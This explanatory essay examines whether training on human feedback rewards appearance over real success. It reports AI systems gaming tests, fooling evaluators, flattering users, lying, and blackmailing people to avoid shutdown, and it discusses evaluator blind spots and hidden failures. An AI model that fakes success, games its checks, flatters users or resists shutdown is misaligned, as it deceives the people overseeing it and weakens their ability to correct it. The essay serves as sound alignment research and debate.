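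When Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models judged whether the answers were true almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking the models to confess was less reliable. The smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

This gives some reason to hope that a model can keep knowledge that training has taught it not to express. The test is more realistic than one with a planted lie, because the developers really did train the models to give misleading answers. But the developers presumably didn't train the models to withstand these particular methods. Unlike the owner of the vault, the researchers could also see which methods worked, because they knew the right answers and had favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully.

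### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Belief-aware RLHF corrects for the evaluator's limits in the learning algorithm. Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues used in their addition experiment, instead describes those limits in the prompt. The model can then learn that a gullible evaluator rewards agreement with a wrong claim, without learning to agree with wrong claims in general. After training, developers describe an excellent evaluator in the prompt and hope that the model behaves accordingly.

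In the addition experiment, rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while accepting one earned 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions. Descriptions that didn't match the rewards made no difference, so the improvement came from the content of the matching descriptions, not just from the longer prompts. The average includes the three failed runs.

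Harris and colleagues also trained a language model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. They then asked it for articles labelled "UNBIASED", a label that had never appeared in training. An AI grader judged the model even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so using labels recovered a little under half of the loss.

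Unlike most of the methods tested on human evaluators, this one was tried with feedback that actively rewarded the wrong behaviour, although only in two small experiments. It also needs an accurate description of what is wrong with the feedback. Harris and colleagues could state in the prompt how suggestible each evaluator was because they had chosen the number themselves. If they had not known that the evaluator was suggestible, they could not have described the problem.

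## The argument that these cases reveal a limit of human feedback

Most of these remedies work only if somebody can find out where the evaluator goes wrong. Some researchers expect that for many important tasks nobody will, and they conclude that human feedback itself has a limit. Their argument has six premises:

1. RLHF selects for behaviour that evaluators approve of.
2. Evaluators' approval depends on what they see and believe.
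3. Some behaviours look better than they are and are easier to reach than real success.
4. Training finds these behaviours.
5. Developers fail to notice and repair them in time.
6. The gap between what systems do and what evaluators can judge grows as systems become more capable.

The conclusion is that RLHF alone cannot secure good outcomes in tasks that people cannot check.

Much of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and the diamond-vault thought experiment, and from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is far more pessimistic. The best-known case for optimism is *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) by Jan Leike, who worked with Christiano on the 2017 experiments. Leike wrote it at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic.

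### Approval as the training signal

Premise 1 is true of RLHF by definition, so the dispute is about how much of today's training it describes. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recounts how Anthropic dealt with models that would, for instance, blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Staff made some examples for the model to imitate, new reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling. The behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. To measure progress, one model puts the system in a tempting situation and another judges what it does, so nobody has to rate the answers one at a time.

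People still decide which data to make and whether the results are acceptable. Leike notes that making synthetic data, reading transcripts and evaluating progress all depend on people being able to understand the models' outputs. People have partly moved from judging individual answers to designing the training. They make fewer judgments there and can take more care over each, but a mistake affects much more of the model's behaviour.

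Formal proof removes more of the human judgment. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however plausible it sounds. Someone must still specify what the software should do, and a program can provably meet the wrong specification. Kleppmann considers writing the specification vastly easier than writing the proof, but most of what people ask of a chatbot has no formal specification.

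Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, but approval can depend on what evaluators see and still be a good signal. OpenAI reported in 2017 that agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on a task's own reward, because the feedback guided learning better. Evaluators can also get better instruments. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

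For training, though, raters need the telescope before they give their ratings, and access to the data isn't always enough. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. Both have the same data, but only the drone can work out the shapes of objects from it. Premise 2 therefore covers cases where people can't interpret the data as well as cases where they can't see it.

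### Whether faking is easier than succeeding

The re-examined reading experiment is the best evidence against premise 3. Once the model and its judge could read the story, accuracy rose along with the reward. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the original model would have gamed its reward to the same extent "with such large gains available from simply being truthful".

Whether faking works better than honest effort depends on how often an honest attempt succeeds and how often a fake passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators approve every correct answer, reject every honest failure and accept 40% of fakes. A model that can solve 70% of the problems gets more approval by solving them. On a harder set, where it can solve only 10%, faking gets four times as much approval as honest work, even though the evaluators are just as good at spotting fakes.

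The length of the evaluation matters too. In a 2022 discussion of Leike's plans, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant grants that fooling people is "obviously easier" when the evaluation is short, but expects good work to become the easier option quite quickly when the evaluation is long and has well-informed critics pointing out holes. RLHF mostly uses short evaluations. The contractors who judged robot clips took seconds, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three to ten minutes.

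Another participant offers a counting argument about plans for making AI safe. Suppose that, of all 10,000-bit texts, 2^200 look like promising plans and only 2^100 of those would work. A plan picked at random from the promising ones would almost never work, with a probability of 2^−100, and selecting more strictly for plans that look promising still wouldn't select for plans that work.

The reply in the same discussion is that this calculation would also count against nearly everything people write to convince each other. Its result also barely changes with the quality of the evaluator, which suggests that it leaves out something important. That seems right, because nobody picks plans at random. People start from what they understand, and a language model starts from text whose writers mostly meant what they wrote. The calculation does show that approval alone is not enough to pick out plans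 that succeed. Something else must also favour them, as it often does in practice.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

Even if a model could easily fool its raters, this does no harm unless training teaches it to. The diamond vault example and Friedl and colleagues' theorem can show only that training might do so.

Leike has some evidence about ordinary training. His team at OpenAI compared how well a model could recognise flawed answers with how well it could point out the flaws when asked. A large gap would mean the model knew about flaws it wasn't reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, and the team then struggled to produce a clean example of the problem, either in toy tasks or with a code dataset made for the purpose. Leike asks why, if getting models to reveal what they know is such a large problem, it is so hard to demonstrate. He was worried, though, that the gap did not shrink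 in larger models.

Christiano gives a different reason for doubt in the comments on his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He doesn't think faked sensors are the most likely failure. He argues that on most plausible routes to a perfect fake, an AI would first make clumsier attempts, in which even a weaker AI could recognise hints of corruption. Those attempts would earn a low reward, which would steer training away from them. He expects this protection to fail eventually, but "quite late".

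This reasoning applies much better to elaborate tampering than to the robot hand. A hand that happened to drift in front of the camera could look convincing straight away, so evaluators had no clumsy early attempts to penalise. Flattery is similar, because a chatbot can agree with someone without practice. Ordinary training is therefore most likely to find simple exploits, which require no plan and no model of the evaluator.

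The recorded cases support premise 4 to about that extent. The false grasp, the flattering GPT-4o update and the mathematics model that fooled its AI judge all came from ordinary optimisation. But these cases were recorded largely because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of training runs end this way.

### The failures that nobody sees

Premise 5 seems to conflict with the history of the robot hand, since its developers noticed the false grasp and added white lines to the scene. OpenAI likewise began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release. Leike's optimism relies on this kind of repair. Developers need a system that works at least a little and a measure of whether each change improves it. He expects models to learn to fool their evaluators "at some point", but thinks a flawed measure can be useful for a good while before then.

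Leike gives a more recent example in his 2026 essay. Early in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was gaming its tests and OpenAI's o3 was lying a lot, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. He says the memo "didn't age well", because the models released later that year behaved much better.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some of the errors and make the rest fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off, and nobody can repair the remaining faults because nobody sees them. Wentworth thinks RLHF also makes problems less visible, and for that reason calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods. He uses the robot hand as an example. He argues that the system needn't be clever for this to happen, because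 people systematically overlook some things and training selects for whatever they overlook.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training produces 100 exploits and developers can see 90 of them. They fix all 90, so every exploit in their records has been repaired, but the ten they can't see remain. Nobody can list the exploits they can't see, so a list of repaired failures is little help in estimating how many remain.

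Christiano applies the idea to a whole society in passages that Wentworth quotes from *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether he should. Christiano imagines law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. For a while people notice such problems and improve their measures. Later the systems become too complicated for that, and people may never reach a consensus that things have gone wrong.

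One commenter on Wentworth's post objects that it treats repair as something that either works or fails. The commenter argues that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it should be judged by whether its net effect is good enough. Wentworth replies that companies would fix the visible problems anyway, because customers complain about them, so alignment researchers add nothing by working on RLHF. That reply addresses how researchers should spend their time, but it doesn't show that RLHF hides more problems than it fixes.

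The commenter also points out that Christiano, whom Wentworth relies on, is much less worried. In his 2019 comments, Christiano expected people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Wentworth gives a probability close to 1 that repeated trial and repair will fail for human-level AI.

The kind of repair matters. The white lines removed the cause of the evaluators' mistake. If the developers had only penalised grasps that looked suspicious, false grasps that looked convincing might have remained. Wentworth warns about such penalties, which he expects developers to use instead of fixing root causes.

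The weakness of the hidden-failures reply is that it fits a clean record as well as a bad one. Leike's 2022 essay describes a method that could partly test it, in which researchers deliberately make some of a model's answers worse and measure how well people notice. If people missed most of the planted flaws, that would support premise 5 without anyone having to find the hidden ones. Catching nearly all of them would offer only limited reassurance, since flaws that have survived training against human judgment may be harder to see than planted ones.

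### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike's main answer to premise 6 is that "evaluation is easier than generation". Football spectators can tell who is winning although they couldn't play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can judge their staff in far less time than the work takes.

His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. When separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike calls this an incredibly high rate, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since both committees can misjudge a paper in the same way.

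Leike also appeals to theoretical computer science. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would not be evidence of how common easily checked problems are. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values, a problem for which he wouldn't know how to write down a test that the right answer would pass.

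He thinks most purchases are like this. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have no reason to fix them. A commenter replies that almost anything can be improved with enough research, and that popular products often have clever details the buyer hadn't appreciated. People also gain a lot by relying on others' work, even when they judge it imperfectly.

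Leike admits that the principle has exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Reviewers who can't safely run a suspicious program might find it easier to rewrite the program than to locate its hidden flaw. The exception matters even if the models aren't malicious, because selecting for approval can also favour flaws that reviewers miss.

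Evaluators can always reject what they don't understand. Leike applies this to the problem of latent knowledge, using the example of a model that writes code relying on its hunch that some number is prime. If the model can't give evidence, an AI assistant can point this out and the developers can discard the code, even though the hunch may be right. This makes the system less efficient. But another commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post observes that the risky outputs are the ones a reviewer confidently misjudges. For example, evaluators who mistook the false grasp for a real one had no reason to reject it.

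In the 2022 discussion, Leike separates two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people can judge plans for AI safety well enough on their own that they never accept a bad one. RLHF would then be enough to train a useful AI safety researcher. Leike thinks this version is probably false, so even he doesn't expect unaided human ratings to be enough. The weak version is that people with AI help are better at judging such plans than at producing them, and he is generally optimistic about that.

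Wentworth answers the idea of AI help for evaluators with a story about a medieval lord who watches a stranger mix gunpowder. One AI tells him the powder will explode. Another tells him the ritual will let him see distant places. However long they argue, he lacks the background to tell which is right, and testing the powder could kill him. Real evaluators are rarely in such a bad position, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment debate helped people with unfamiliar topics, though only modestly.

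Leike's principle also doesn't fully answer premise 6. Judging may be easier than doing when the judge and the doer are equally able, but the premise is about systems that become more able than their judges. A chess beginner can count the pieces and still not know whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is sound. Leike replies that people needn't judge a superintelligence directly. He says they need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still understand, and which can then help with the next system.

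By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever about alignment, but he described current work as being "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer and had made little progress. He expects that once people no longer understand what models do, training will feel like improving a score "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Hubinger agrees with Leike that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

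A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect the gap to grow. Developers can measure progress in AI capabilities by fairly objective results, ultimately including revenue, but they can evaluate alignment only by human judgment that may be faulty, so capabilities could improve faster. Leike thinks some parts of alignment research can also be measured, such as how well safeguards withstand automated attacks. On present evidence, premise 6 is plausible for work that has no clear measure of success, but doubtful for work that people can test or prove.

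### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion is that RLHF can reward appearance. It needs only premises 1 and 2 and a single case in which training produces an easy fake. Lang and colleagues' theory shows how this can happen, and the robot hand is a credible example. The conclusion would hold even if developers had repaired every known case, because it doesn't depend on premise 5 or 6.

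The conclusion that RLHF usually rewards appearance requires premises 3 and 4 to hold in most of the tasks RLHF is used for. The corrected reading experiment counts against this, because the model learned to answer more questions correctly. "Usually" could also mean either in most models or in most answers. Nearly every trained model may have some habit that evaluators overrate, such as agreeing too readily, while most of its answers are still honest attempts. Nobody has measured either frequency across a representative set of tasks.

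A catastrophe would require all six premises to be true. People would also have to rely on the system for something important, other safeguards would have to miss the failure, and the damage would have to be irreversible. A single exploit in the wrong place might be enough, even if exploits were rare.

Even those who take this possibility seriously disagree about what it would look like. Christiano thinks developers can probably train systems not to kill people just by rewarding behaviour that looks acceptable on video. In his scenario, the videos still look fine after things have gone wrong, because the real problem is too complicated for people to understand. The researcher Carl Shulman replies that this partial failure wouldn't last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align the next systems and undo the damage, and if they couldn't, they would soon lose control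 altogether.

The conclusion of the six-premise argument can be read in two ways. If "cannot secure" means "cannot guarantee", the conclusion needs little more than premises 1 and 2 and the possibility of an exploit. Premise 5 is then easy to accept, because developers can hardly notice by inspection what nobody can check. If "cannot secure" means that RLHF will probably fail in such tasks, the conclusion depends on how often training leads to exploits in those tasks, which the evidence doesn't settle.

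### The smiley-face story, with less power and more correction

In the old story about a machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, as in the newer cases, something satisfies the signal without serving the signal's purpose. The other details vary from case to case.

| | Smile machine | Robot hand | Chatbot trained on ratings | Diamond vault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What satisfies the signal | Tiny drawings or paralysed faces | A hand in front of the object | A convincing wrong answer | A false picture of the diamond |
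| Source of the goal | Examples fixed in advance | Ratings during training | Ratings, renewed for later versions | A model of people's judgments |
| Correction | None | White lines in the scene | Retraining or withdrawal, if people notice | None while the picture is perfect |
| Power | A galaxy | One simulated hand | Influence over its users | Control of a building |

The first element researchers abandoned was the fixed, literal goal. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalls worrying whether a robot told to clean up would leave a house of cards standing, as it should. She says researchers used to pretend that a perfect reward function "falls from the sky", and then turned to learning it from human feedback. RLHF lets people correct the goal as they go, which the smile machine's makers could not do.

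One reading is that the newer cases show the old worry was justified and does not depend on a literal-minded superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected the signal and its purpose to diverge once a machine had gained the power to produce smiles by force. The robot hand had no such power, but an unlucky camera angle was enough to make them diverge. Chatbots that flatter people into clicking thumbs-up are also a mild version of the manufactured agreement he predicted.

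The cases can also be read as reducing the worry to an engineering fault. The robot hand failed in a simulation, where it could do no damage, and its developers fixed the problem by changing the scene. In the old story, the machine behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, so nobody gets to correct its first visible failure. Quintin Pope's advice in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". But evaluators reward an exploit because they mistake it for a good action, so following the advice means finding out what they are missing. That is an engineering problem if a suitable tool for doing so exists.

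The engineering reading is the better one for the robot hand, but for the vault it assumes that somebody can build the instrument, which is the point in dispute. An engineering fault can also do great harm before anyone corrects it. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would not have revealed the harm the lead did to people, because it took decades of widespread use to show.
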